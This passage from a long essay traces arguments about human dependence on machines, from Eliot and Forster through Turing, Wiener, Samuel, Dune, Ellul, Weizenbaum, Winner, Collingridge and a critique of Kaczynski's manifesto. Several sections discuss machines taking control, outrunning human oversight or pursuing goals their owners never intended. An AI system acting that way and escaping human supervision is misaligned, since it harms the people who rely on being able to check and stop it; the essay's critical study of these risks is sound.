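The narrator, who calls himself a "reflective carp", replies that he may be better than Trost at imagining the result because he is closer to the human average. He argues that each invention makes others possible and has effects its inventor didn't foresee, so he sees no reason why a machine shouldn't eventually feed itself and reproduce by budding. By then, he says, most people will have become "pale, pulpy" creatures because machines will have left them so little to do, and the few remaining inventors will have worn out their nerves trying to keep up. Natural selection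 will then eliminate humans.

The narrator asks Trost to show why something *shouldn't* happen, which is a weak way to establish that it will. Small similarly objects that he jumps from processes nobody could know about to emphatic claims about their consequences. But he also makes the last step harder than necessary by having the machines bud like living things. A commenter on an online reprint of Eliot's essay calls this an odd oversight, since factories were already using machines to make machines.

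Eliot makes an important change to Butler's order of events. Butler's professor expected machines to surpass people who were still fairly capable. In Eliot's version, people lose their skills first, while they are still in charge, so nobody is able to resist when they need to. The physiology is a joke, but Trost and the narrator disagree about a factual question. Trost thinks people will use their freed time to develop harder skills, and the narrator thinks most won't. Neither man offers any evidence, and the answer could easily differ from one skill to another.

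The end Eliot imagines is also worse than Butler's. The contented party in *Erewhon* looked forward to kind masters, but her narrator pictures a planet of machines that hold discussions and make speeches without any awareness, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". If nobody is left to experience anything, it's hard to see who benefits from the machines' efficient work, and that is a better reason for alarm than the professor's wounded pride. This worry depends, however, on the narrator's disputed view that consciousness is an "idle parasite" that contributes nothing to what people do. If it does contribute something, machines that did everything people do might be conscious too.

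At the end Trost demands to know whose premises these are. The narrator says they seem to be flying about in the air like germs, and that "Nobody really holds them." He compares them to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running away from an explosion. Small reads the chapter as a parody of writing about the future, and thinks neither man in it reasons well. This reading fits the tone and resembles what Butler told Darwin about his own machines.

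Still, the disclaimer fits some of the premises better than others. The biologist T. H. Huxley had argued in 1874 that consciousness has no more effect on the body than a steam whistle has on a locomotive, and even people who agreed with him presumably went on behaving as if their thoughts mattered. But anyone who practises the piano for fear of getting worse believes the premise about disuse and acts on it.

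### Forster's Machine and the people who could not leave it

In *The Machine Stops* (1909), by the English novelist E. M. Forster, people live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room where buttons bring food, music, a bath and the faces of distant friends. Forster later said he wrote the story in reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early visions of heaven. The characters lose their ways of living without the Machine one at a time, though no cleverer species defeats them.

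Vashti, who gives lectures from her room, reluctantly crosses the world by air-ship because her son Kuno wants to see her in person. He tells her that he rebuilt his muscles by walking and climbed to the earth's surface through an old ventilation shaft, but the Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, dragged him back. Vashti is appalled and leaves.

Some years later the authorities abolish respirators, which people need to visit the surface. Few people object, since few had wanted to go, and lecturers argue that the surface is best studied through other people's lectures. People also begin to worship the Machine openly. Meanwhile the staff who maintain it become increasingly specialised, until nobody alive understands the whole Machine.

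Then gasping sounds begin to interrupt the music, the fruit goes mouldy and the bath water smells. People complain, receive assurances and get used to the faults. When the beds stop appearing, a committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Finally, communication stops, the light and air fail, and everyone underground dies, including Vashti and Kuno.

The loss of the respirators may be the best illustration of exit cost in any of these works. It changes almost nobody's life on the day it happens, but it makes leaving the Machine fatal, where before it had only been unpleasant. The driver's road atlas disappeared in the same way. Exit cost therefore matters even to people who are happy with a machine, because the machine may stop working.

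Forster's version also needs fewer assumptions than Butler's, because it doesn't require machines to have aims or to become cleverer than people. Kuno complains that "we cannot make it do our will now", but this can mean that nobody knows how to control it. The outcome is plainly bad, too, since everyone who depends on the Machine suffocates.

The weak point in Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is the idea that a society will collapse if nobody understands the whole system it depends on. Nobody in 1909 understood everything that brought food to London, yet the city was fed. A complicated system can survive as long as specialists can repair each part and people have an alternative when a part fails. Forster removed both protections by giving the whole world one Machine and one repair system, which nothing else could repair. A society with several independent systems could lose one and get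 by on the others. His story is therefore a better argument for having backups than against depending on machines.

In "The Machine Stops" (1909), E. M. Forster's account of how people get used to faults is more convincing than his account of how they come to worship the Machine. Each defect is too small to be worth a quarrel, one of the mechanisms on Volokh's list, and after a few months people accept it as normal. Complaints that might have led to repairs stop when repairs are most urgent. More than a century later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the story to warn about the loss of human skills.

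Kuno has seen people living on the surface, outside the Machine, and he dies expecting them to carry on. Vashti fears that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow. Kuno replies that humanity has learnt its lesson, but Forster gives the reader no particular reason to believe him.

### Turing's forecast

Alan Turing, a mathematician who had helped to design some of the first electronic computers, gave a talk titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Turing (1951) asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He said intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Machine thinking would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", he argued.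 The machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

Turing cites Butler but uses very little of his argument. He leaves out custom, cheap clothing and hungry millions, and keeps only the machines' superior thinking. This leaves a gap just before the conclusion, because being cleverer than someone isn't the same as controlling him. A brilliant civil servant, for example, may spend thirty years carrying out the orders of dull ministers. If he ends up running the department, it is usually because they can't manage without his advice. Dependence could fill the gap, but Turing doesn't mention it.

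In another broadcast that year, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Whether anyone could safely turn off the power would depend on what else was running on it. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland dismissed these passages as "comic-strip stuff", while Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Gonçalves reads them as satire of intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. In a 1947 lecture, Turing divided the people who would work with a new computer into masters, who planned its instructions, and servants, who fed it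 cards. He said the machine would eventually replace both, but the masters might resist by making their work seem mysterious and using "well chosen gibberish". He wrote about intellectuals' anxieties again in papers of 1948 and 1950.

On this reading, Turing welcomed the humbling. He imagined private owners raising machines that learned as children do, and Gonçalves thinks Turing hoped these machines would spread power more widely. Gonçalves concedes that machine intelligence now seems to be concentrating power in a few hands.

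The evidence about Turing's target is good, because the same complaint turns up year after year. But Turing may well have believed the prediction as well as enjoyed the joke. Gonçalves also argues that he sincerely believed such machines were possible, and if he had only wanted to tease professors about their jobs, he could have stopped before the sentence about control. His mother recalled that he was especially fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens.

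### Wiener's fast machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a lecture in December 1959, he defended Butler's warning against people who found it silly. They assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and inferred that people can always step in and change what it does. Wiener (1960) rejects that inference in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the version of the lecture printed in *Science*. He says that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, while the new ones also did some thinking and communicating.

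His argument depends on the speed of machines, which can do many tasks much faster than people can. People may eventually work out why a machine did what it did, but that could be long after it has finished. To prevent a disaster, they have to understand the machine while it is still running. A machine that people could stop at any moment may therefore be out of their control, because they don't know when they need to stop it.

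Wiener compares an off switch without timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient may have sound muscles, but he can't stand up because he can't sense what position his body is in.

Some of Wiener's other examples fit the argument less well. He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had enough time to notice the problem, but he had asked for bottles when he wanted profit, and he didn't check the results. Wiener makes this separate point too, warning that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Nuclear war combines the two problems, because a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, and nobody would have time to reconsider.

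In *Erewhon*, the change is too slow to shock people into resisting, while in Wiener's argument it is too fast for them to resist. Wiener's argument isn't a slippery slope by itself, since a single fast machine could be enough, but it becomes one when people keep speeding up the work around a human check. For example, if a bank has a clerk approve every loan that a program recommends, the clerk reads every application when the program handles ten a day. At ten thousand a day, the clerk keeps customers waiting, and the bank has a motive to remove him or let him approve files unread.

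Wiener's second argument compares machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be obedient, but also intelligent enough to help. Wiener objects that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and supposes that many clever Greek slaves dominated their duller Roman masters. He says that as machines work at a higher level, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer.

This is the weaker of the two arguments. The Greek slave already had wishes of his own when he was enslaved, and Wiener doesn't show that an intelligent machine must have any. A more modest version still holds. A master who can't follow his slave's reasoning has to take the slave's advice on trust, so even a loyal slave will decide much of what the master does.

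### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program Wiener had been discussing, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", doesn't work by magic and has no will. He argues that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he says, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also quotes his reply: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

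Samuel's denial that machines have wills is a good answer to the argument about slaves, but it barely addresses the argument about speed, which applies equally to a machine without a will. Wiener had used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy orders a broom to fetch water, can't make it stop, and nearly drowns because it keeps following his order. Samuel's term, subsidiary intentions, is a calmer name for much the same problem. A programmer who asks for as many bottles as possible has also asked for a great deal of glass, whether or not he thought about it.

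A program's output follows from its instructions and data, but people may not be able to predict it. The claim that nothing comes out of a program that nobody put in is therefore true only in a sense that gives little comfort. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, was losing patience with the slogan that computers do only what their programmers tell them. Good (1962) wrote that it had been useful for explaining early computers to beginners but had "begun to wear thin".

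Samuel's explanation of why his program beat him helps Wiener's case. Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune*, that Samuel insisted the machine wasn't superior to people. Samuel said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Wiener was worried about exactly this situation. A person who needs years to check a move can't check it before the machine plays it, and in checkers he loses the game as a result.

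Samuel had a better argument, which Burck also reports. He said that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine is to copy. If so, people could never build a machine that they were too slow to understand, because they would have to understand its intelligence before they could build it. This would have answered Wiener directly, but it has turned out to be wrong, since engineers now train language models on enormous amounts of text and often can't say how a model arrived at its answer.

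Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". After Wiener's death in 1964, in draft comments on one of his own older papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. He added that computers had become far better at handling information than Wiener had expected in 1952, and that this would have greatly increased Wiener's alarm.

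Nothing like the catastrophe Wiener described had happened by 1981, but he had said that the danger would grow as machines improved, so two decades with fairly weak machines were a poor test. Wiener argued more convincingly about whether people can supervise the machines they build, and Samuel about whether those machines will want anything. Wiener described a way people could lose control but did not estimate how likely it was.

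### The wish to hand over decisions

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener offers two explanations for why people would give important decisions to machines they can't check. He blames people he calls gadget worshipers, who admire machines because they are free of human limits on speed and accuracy. He also suspects a second motive, which he admits is harder to prove in any given case. People who face a dangerous decision want somebody else to be responsible for it, and they can shift that responsibility to a device that nobody fully understands but everyone presumes to be objective. He compares this to the use of blank cartridges in a firing squad, which lets each shooter believe he may not have fired a fatal shot.

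This adds a motive that Butler's argument lacked. People delegate dull tasks for convenience, but the wish to escape blame would lead them to delegate the gravest ones, where human judgement matters most.

Early in 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether it was too late to halt automation. In the interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he says that what has been done is irrevocable because nobody can destroy the knowledge that computers are possible, which he compares to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But he adds that people have held back advances before, and that a country with a new weapon doesn't have to use it at once. Limiting the use of machines while keeping the knowledge would be a kind of stopping point that the Erewhonians, who burned their books on mechanics, never tried. Robert Fano, who was building a very large computer system at MIT, told the same magazine that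 stopping computers would be like trying to keep a river from the sea, though he thought people could build dams.

Burck separates the fear that people will hand their decisions to computers from the fear that computers will become too clever. He takes the first fear mainly from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had also written in *Science*. They thought that a computer's neat, consistent answers tempt people to skip questions of value. For instance, a program might choose a new highway's route from physical measurements, without accounting for how ugly the result would be. They also feared that military systems would react so quickly that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to use their own judgment.

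Burck grants that they have a point but thinks they assume people will take the worst possible course. He says competition will prevent this in business, because nothing would expose a company to smart rivals more than handing over its responsibility to a machine.

Butler's professor had said that competition forces people to adopt machines, and Burck says that it stops them from relying on machines too much. Both can be right, because competition punishes firms for trusting bad programs and for distrusting good ones. In 1964 most programs were bad at business decisions, so competition favoured human judgement, but it would favour relying on programs once they improved. This doesn't trouble Burck, because he says that a computer with more brainpower than people would also have better judgement. But as Wiener's example of the apprentice shows, a machine can be excellent at reaching a goal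 that its owner never meant to set.

### *Dune* and the Butlerian Jihad

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set after the point where most versions of the argument end. Thousands of years before the story opens, people rose up and destroyed their computers and conscious robots in a war called the Butlerian Jihad. The war lasted 93 years, according to the novel's glossary, and the whole society has grown up around the commandment it left behind: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

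An old woman of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood, explains the reason to the young hero, Paul Atreides. She says people once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". The danger she describes comes from the people who own the machines. Butler's reply that machines are extra limbs had left that possibility open. Samuel's refutation doesn't rule it out either, because such an owner would want a machine with no will of its own.

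If the trouble is other men, though, banning machines addresses it only indirectly, and in *Dune* the ban doesn't work very well. An emperor and noble houses rule everyone else. The nobles employ Mentats, people trained from childhood to calculate as computers once did. The pilots who guide ships between the stars rely on a drug called spice, which comes from a single planet, and Paul wins the throne by threatening to destroy the supply. The society has replaced its dependence on computers with another that is at least as hard to give up.

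The ban is total only for thinking machines. Aircraft, weapons and factories remain, and the glossary mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst effects of the Jihad and still excel in machinery. The Erewhonians banned machines by date of invention, whereas Herbert's ban depends on what a machine does. Religion protects it, so nobody has to defend it again whenever someone invents a useful calculator. Herbert thus suggests a way to hold a stopping point, although his empire, like Erewhon, is fictional and has no foreign rival.

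Many readers assume that the Jihad is named after Samuel Butler. The best evidence is that the societies in both books destroyed their advanced machines in a long war and still forbid new ones. "Butlerian" is also the natural word for a follower of Butler, as "Darwinian" is for a follower of Darwin. Butler's name was also in the news while Herbert, a newspaperman, was working on the novel. Pessimists Archive reports that the press called Wiener a new and better-educated Samuel Butler when covering his warnings.

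Herbert's own *Dune* novels don't explain the name, and later books by other people disagree about it. *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984) traces it to Jehanne Butler, while the prequels by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson trace it to Serena Butler. Both explanations are fictional and were written long after 1965, so they are weak evidence of what Herbert had in mind. He could also have named a fictional Butler after the real one. Samuel Butler is probably the source, but the evidence is circumstantial and rests on likeness.

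In the AI debate of 2025 and 2026, "Butlerian Jihad" is loose shorthand for banning AI or refusing to use it. Opponents of AI use it as a rallying cry, often half-jokingly, and enthusiasts use it to make them sound like fanatics. Some people had already meant it seriously, including the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who called for a Butlerian Jihad in a 2021 essay and proposed forbidding AI research on moral grounds, like the creation of human-animal hybrids.

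People use the phrase to ask for very different things. Herbert's commandment would rule out the navigation app along with everything more advanced, while someone who wants companies to stop training more powerful models could keep the app. The phrase also tends to make people think of a war against rebellious robots, an idea that comes more from the prequels than from the old woman's warning in 1965.

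## Technology as a system that cannot be accepted in part, 1954 to 2000

In 1954 the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that no society can keep some modern methods and reject others, because they depend on one another so closely that people must take them all or give them all up. The people in *Dune*, published eleven years later, make the kind of choice he had ruled out when they keep their aircraft and factories and ban only thinking machines. If Ellul was right, it makes no sense to ask where a society should stop, since it cannot stop partway.

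### Ellul and the single system

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, Ellul writes about "technique", by which he means any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient one known. An office filing system, an advertising campaign and the organisation of an army all count. His two laws are that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and that it tends to accelerate because inventors can combine each new method with all the existing ones.

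Some of this growth comes from people repairing the damage that earlier methods did. Garbage grinders in kitchen sinks make housework easier, for example, but the waste pollutes the rivers. Towns then need new ways to purify their drinking water. The bacteria that break down the waste need a great deal of oxygen, so engineers have to find a way to add oxygen to the rivers. Butler's professor had explained each further step by competition and population. Ellul adds that one machine can create a problem that people solve with another. But a town could instead ban the grinders and go back to dustbins, at least while few kitchens have one.

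Ellul argues that a technique has only one real use, the most efficient one, and that people can either follow its rules or leave it alone. He therefore rejects the common view that technology is harmless in itself and that the trouble lies in how people use it. For him, a motorist who deliberately runs over his neighbour is committing a crime, which has nothing to do with what cars are for.

One of his two main examples is atomic energy. He says that researchers had to develop the bomb before the power station, because the power station poses all the same problems and more. This is partly wrong. Physicists in Chicago had a reactor running in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and running a power station doesn't require knowing how to set off a bomb. Many countries have nuclear power and no nuclear weapons. But the two share a lot of physics and equipment, and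 a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. Accepting nuclear power therefore makes the bomb easier to get and so more likely, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can have one without the other.

Ellul's example of the police is more persuasive. A file on criminals becomes more useful as it covers more people, and the police would have to watch everyone to be sure of catching every offender. In 1951 the head of the Paris police described files on anybody his officers had ever suspected, including people who had never had a case against them. Ellul says no party or government needs to have planned this, because each improvement makes the public feel safer. The incentive is real, but legislators can resist it. Britain began deleting the DNA profiles of people without convictions after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 against keeping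 them indefinitely.

Ellul concedes that people can abandon a technique that proves harmful. In Brazil, planters cleared forests to grow sugar cane, the rivers became torrents, and the topsoil washed away. But he says people will give up such a method, if they ever do, only because of a new technical advance. This makes his theory very hard to test, because keeping a harmful method confirms the theory and replacing it counts merely as technical progress. His definition of use also makes the theory hard to test, since he doesn't count restrained use of a technique as technical use.

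He comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. He says that the existing state of technique alone determines what comes next, and that human intervention is incidental. *Confronting the Technological Society*, an anniversary essay on the book in The New Atlantis, grants his critics that he sometimes sinks into "angsty fatalism". But he limits his first law to technique as a whole, and allows that any particular technique may run into a barrier. So even if he is right, a town may still be able to do without navigation apps.

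### Weizenbaum and the computer that arrived just in time

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became a critic of his own field after writing ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Many users were sure it understood them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people had made computers indispensable and could have done otherwise.

In *Eliza's world*, a tribute written after Weizenbaum's death, Nicholas Carr quotes the central passage. Weizenbaum says a computer becomes indispensable to an institution once it is so enmeshed in the institution's workings that removing it would wreck the whole. He admits that this is "virtually a tautology", but thinks it useful because it reminds people that bringing in computers may be "an irreversible commitment". Butler's professor had described the same kind of lock-in with steam power and population. Weizenbaum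 applies the idea to organisations and adds that they didn't need the machine until they had rebuilt themselves around it.

Air defence is one of Weizenbaum's examples. According to *Computer power conserves power* (2021), a blog post that collects passages from his book, he cites a memorandum in which the engineer J. W. Forrester told the US Navy that human organisations couldn't pass on information fast enough for modern air warfare. Forrester's solution was the computer. Weizenbaum argues that the armed forces could instead have reorganised by giving decisions to smaller units closer to the events, but computers let them keep central control. He agrees that the computer arrived "just in time", but says it saved institutions that would otherwise have had to change.

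He tells a similar story about business. Managers who had decided to buy a computer often studied their operations to find out what it should do. Many of these studies found large improvements that needed no computer, but the firms often bought one anyway, for fashion or prestige.

Weizenbaum is right that people's inability to do without a machine now doesn't show that they needed it when they adopted it. Showing that the alternatives would have worked is harder. His evidence is good for business, because the managers had found the alternatives themselves. It is weaker for air defence, where the speed of Soviet bombers determined how quickly the system had to respond, and a slower one might have lost a war. Butler's argument from competition applies there, whatever the generals' motives were.

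In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that computers had affected society much less than the press suggested, and that airline reservation systems and computerised hospitals served only a small and mostly affluent minority. Four years later, he called the computer essential to society's survival. Both claims could be true if a few institutions depended on computers and everybody else depended on those institutions, but he may also have exaggerated both claims.

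The 1972 essay suggests another reason computers are hard to give up. Many of the programs that managers, officials and generals relied on weren't based on any theory that anyone could state. Programmers had patched them together until they worked. An organisation that can't say how its program reaches its results will struggle to replace it, even with something simpler.

Weizenbaum was not a determinist. He wrote that "technology is our dream" and that people must decide how it ends. In the book's preface, reprinted in Computers and People (1976), he says that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reports that Weizenbaum would also renounce projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. That rule would exclude a great deal, possibly including the microscope, which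 is Weizenbaum's own example of an invention with a far-reaching side effect. The microscope led to the germ theory of disease and helped to weaken the authority of the Church. Nobody could have foreseen this in the seventeenth century or undone it later.

### Winner on drift and on unplugging things

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) looks for a position between determinism and free choice, and proposes the term "technological drift". He argues that people choose each machine for narrow reasons, but the effects combine to take society somewhere nobody intended. Winner, a political theorist, later became well known for arguing that machines embody political arrangements.

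His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders soon bought their own, because snowmobiles let them round up the reindeer in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter close to their animals, the tame reindeer went wild, and after that only an organised sweep of snowmobiles could bring them in. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase was too hard on pregnant females. Many families couldn't afford to buy and maintain the machines, so they sold their animals and left herding, and a society of near equals quickly became unequal.

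This real case supports the first three premises of the slippery-slope argument better than anything in Butler or Forster. Snowmobiles appealed to the herders who bought them. Once the reindeer were wild, anyone who wanted to go back to skis would have had to tame a herd first, so going back had become harder even though the snowmobile hadn't changed. After that, as Winner says, the herders' decisions were mostly adaptations to a situation they were already in. The case gives less support to the premise about the end. Many Skolts lost their livelihood and their standing to better-equipped neighbours and a cash economy, but people still decided when to hold the roundup.

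Drift also causes trouble for democratic politics. In the usual American theory, people who see a threat to their interests organise and bargain. But Winner points out that if a machine's effects come as a surprise, the people it harms will organise too late to do more than ask for compensation.

Langdon Winner proposes that people take technical systems apart to learn what they depend on. He calls this "epistemological Luddism" and insists that it doesn't mean smashing anything. A group might agree to do without cars, television or telephones for a time and record its discomforts and broken habits. Its members would then decide whether they wanted the machine back, and on what terms. A school or public agency could disconnect part of its equipment in the same way. Winner expects some chaos and would treat it as data. In the experiment he likes best, people refuse to repair a failing system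 and see what they do without it.

This is a way to measure exit cost, which most writers on the subject have only guessed at. But short trials by volunteers would give a biased estimate. The people who volunteer to live without a telephone are probably those who will miss it least. A week is also too short for anyone to relearn an old skill, so the trial may make leaving look harder than it would be in the long run. And one person's trial can't show how hard it would be for everyone to leave together. If the driver from the navigation example leaves her app at home for a week, she will find out how much of the city she remembers, but her employer won't give her directions, as he would have to if no driver had the app. Nor can a trial be run in a hospital's intensive care unit, where the answer might matter most, because Winner rules out anything that endangers life.

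### Collingridge's dilemma

Winner also suggests that people should avoid technical systems that can't be changed later, though he worries that such maxims sound utopian. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, made this idea the centre of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but so many other things depend on cars that changing them is difficult.

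This can happen in a hypothetical town that adopts a machine. Giving the machine up in year t would spare the town harm worth 10t but cause losses worth 5 × 1.5^t, including the loss of the machine's benefits. The harm grows by the same amount each year, while the losses from giving the machine up grow by 50% each year.

| Year | Harm avoided by leaving | Exit cost | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
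| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | Yes |
| 6 | 60 | 57 | Yes |
| 7 | 70 | 85 | No |
| 10 | 100 | 288 | No |

Leaving is worthwhile from year 1 to year 6 but never after that, because from year 7 the exit cost rises by more than 40 a year and the harm by only 10. If the town first notices the harm in year 7, staying is already the sensible decision. The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the exit cost started at 5 and rose by 5 a year, leaving would be worthwhile in every year after the first, and the town could delay the decision.

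Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to predict the harm early, so he recommended keeping decisions reversible. He considered a decision good if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, then undo it at little expense. He accepted that this flexibility usually costs money. The town might maintain its old equipment and keep training people to use it. If that held the growth of the exit cost to 20 per cent a year, leaving would be worth the cost until year 20. In year 7 it would cost 18 instead of 85.

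Croy objects that Collingridge can't say how much flexibility to buy. Suppose the town's precautions cost 3 a year, or 21 by year 7. If the harm appears, the town can pay 18 to avoid a loss of 70, so the precautions have saved it 52. If the harm never appears, it has wasted 21. The precautions are worth buying only if the chance of harm is above about 0.4, and Collingridge says that nobody can estimate such a chance for a new technology. Croy thinks Collingridge exaggerates. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could foresee the effects of cars. Croy advises making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to reverse, but not requiring this of all of them. This is sensible, and a town that can't estimate the chance of harm can still follow it.

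The record since 1980 is better than Collingridge might have expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares his dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that the dilemma is real, partly because businesses and other interest groups grow up around a technology and resist control, but that industrial countries have still managed many risks well. They were able to clean up car exhaust after millions of dirty cars were on the road because chemists already understood the pollutants. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, but the article judges its safety record a success, which it attributes to operators being able to build several layers of protection into a small number of plants.

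These successes don't fully answer the argument about dependence. Cleaner exhausts made cars less harmful but no easier to give up. If the aim is to reduce harm, that may be enough, and a society can live well with machines it could never abandon. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists the kinds of risk that have been hardest to manage, including risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to a technology, and risks from broad, loosely defined technical abilities. Deskilling belongs to the first group because the harm comes from what people stop doing, which instruments can't detect as they can air pollution.

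### Kaczynski's argument against compromise

Collingridge wanted people to keep the option of turning back. Theodore Kaczynski's *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) argues that people can't keep that option for long, and that the only remedy is to destroy industrial society. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. His crimes don't settle whether his argument is sound, and later writers who abhorred the crimes took parts of the argument seriously.

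Like Ellul, he holds that technology is a single system whose good parts people can't keep without the bad. Modern medicine, for instance, needs chemistry, computers and a rich industrial economy. The rest of his case against compromise runs roughly as follows:

1. A new technology begins as an option, but society then changes around it until people have to use it.
2. Each advance looks desirable when people consider it alone, so they have little reason to resist it.
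3. Once people and institutions depend on an innovation, they can never do without it, unless a still more advanced one replaces it.
4. Laws and customs that limit technology eventually break down, while the technology remains available.
5. So no compromise between technology and freedom can last.

His example of the first step is the car. At first it took nothing away from people who preferred to walk. Then came traffic laws, licences and insurance, and cities spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines a harmless treatment for stress. If many people take it, society can put everyone under more pressure, until few can cope without the treatment.

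The first premise is true of many technologies, but to very different degrees. An office worker in Houston may have to drive, while one in central Tokyo can easily live without a car, although both cities have had cars for about a century. Planners and voters seem to be responsible for much of the difference. Kaczynski would reply that a passenger on public transport has even less control over her movements than a driver. That may be so, but his complaint would then be about living in a large city, not about having to use cars, and people had timetables and crowds before they had cars.

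He overstates the second premise. He says that the telephone had many advantages and no disadvantages, but it also let salesmen interrupt people's dinners. People also resist some technologies from the start, such as nuclear weapons. The argument needs only the weaker claim that most advances look good to those who adopt them, which is hard to deny.

Kaczynski's third premise makes an exception for machines that are replaced by more advanced ones, and this exception matters more than he realises. It resembles Ellul's concession about abandoned techniques, and it protects the claim from most counterexamples, since people usually stop using a machine because they have found something better. But it also lets people become less dependent, because a more advanced replacement doesn't have to increase their dependence. The driver could switch to a newer app that keeps its maps on her phone and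 works without any company's servers. She would still depend on an app, but no distant firm could change it overnight. If societies can choose replacements partly for how easy they are to leave, technological progress can make machines easier to give up as well as harder. Kaczynski assumes that every replacement increases dependence, and he gives no reason why it must.

The fourth premise is right in the very long run but much less alarming over the next fifty years. Suppose that a law against some technology has a 2 per cent chance of lapsing each year and, once lapsed, a 20 per cent chance each year of being restored. The law will almost certainly lapse at some point, as Kaczynski says, but most lapses will be short. If the exit cost grows as it did in the town, giving up the technology remains worthwhile for the first six years. About a quarter of lapses would last longer than that, and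 the first of these would take roughly two centuries to occur on average. A ban on building something also leaves factories unbuilt and engineers untrained, which makes the law easier to keep.

Kaczynski illustrates his conclusion with two neighbours. The stronger one demands some of the weaker one's land, settles for half of what he asked, and comes back later for more, until he owns everything. In making this comparison, Kaczynski assumes what he needs to prove. One neighbour can gain land only if the other loses it, but a telephone can give people freedom as well as take it away. The strong neighbour also has a single aim, whereas technology has no aims of its own, and the people who develop it have different aims and sometimes want the same freedoms as everyone else.

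### Why revolution does not follow

Even if all of Kaczynski's premises were true, they wouldn't support a revolution. He says no social arrangement can permanently protect against technology. But a ban on industry after a revolution would itself be a social arrangement, and so would the ideology he hopes will sustain it. He tries to avoid this problem by having the revolutionaries smash the factories and burn the technical books, much as the Erewhonians did, but people built industrial society the first time without those books. Butler's 300-year compromise has the same weakness.

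He also says that reformers lose because they relax after a victory while scientists keep working. But revolutionaries relax too. He cites the French and Russian revolutions as examples of what revolutionary commitment can achieve, yet the Soviet government began a crash programme of industrialisation little more than a decade after the Russian Revolution.

Kaczynski admits that many people would die in a sudden breakdown, because the world's population can't feed itself without advanced technology. He argues that the system may collapse anyway, and that a later collapse would be worse. But he says at the start of the essay that the system may also survive, so he is proposing a certain disaster to prevent a possible one. He adds that many people value freedom and dignity more than a long life. Someone who believes this may risk her own life for freedom, but that belief gives her no right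 to choose for the billions who would starve.

The true parts of his premises support a much more modest conclusion. A technology often becomes harder to give up without anyone noticing, so people should check early how hard it would be to stop using it, and sacrifice something to keep that option open. Collingridge had said this fifteen years earlier without calling for destruction.

### Kurzweil, Joy, and Brown and Duguid

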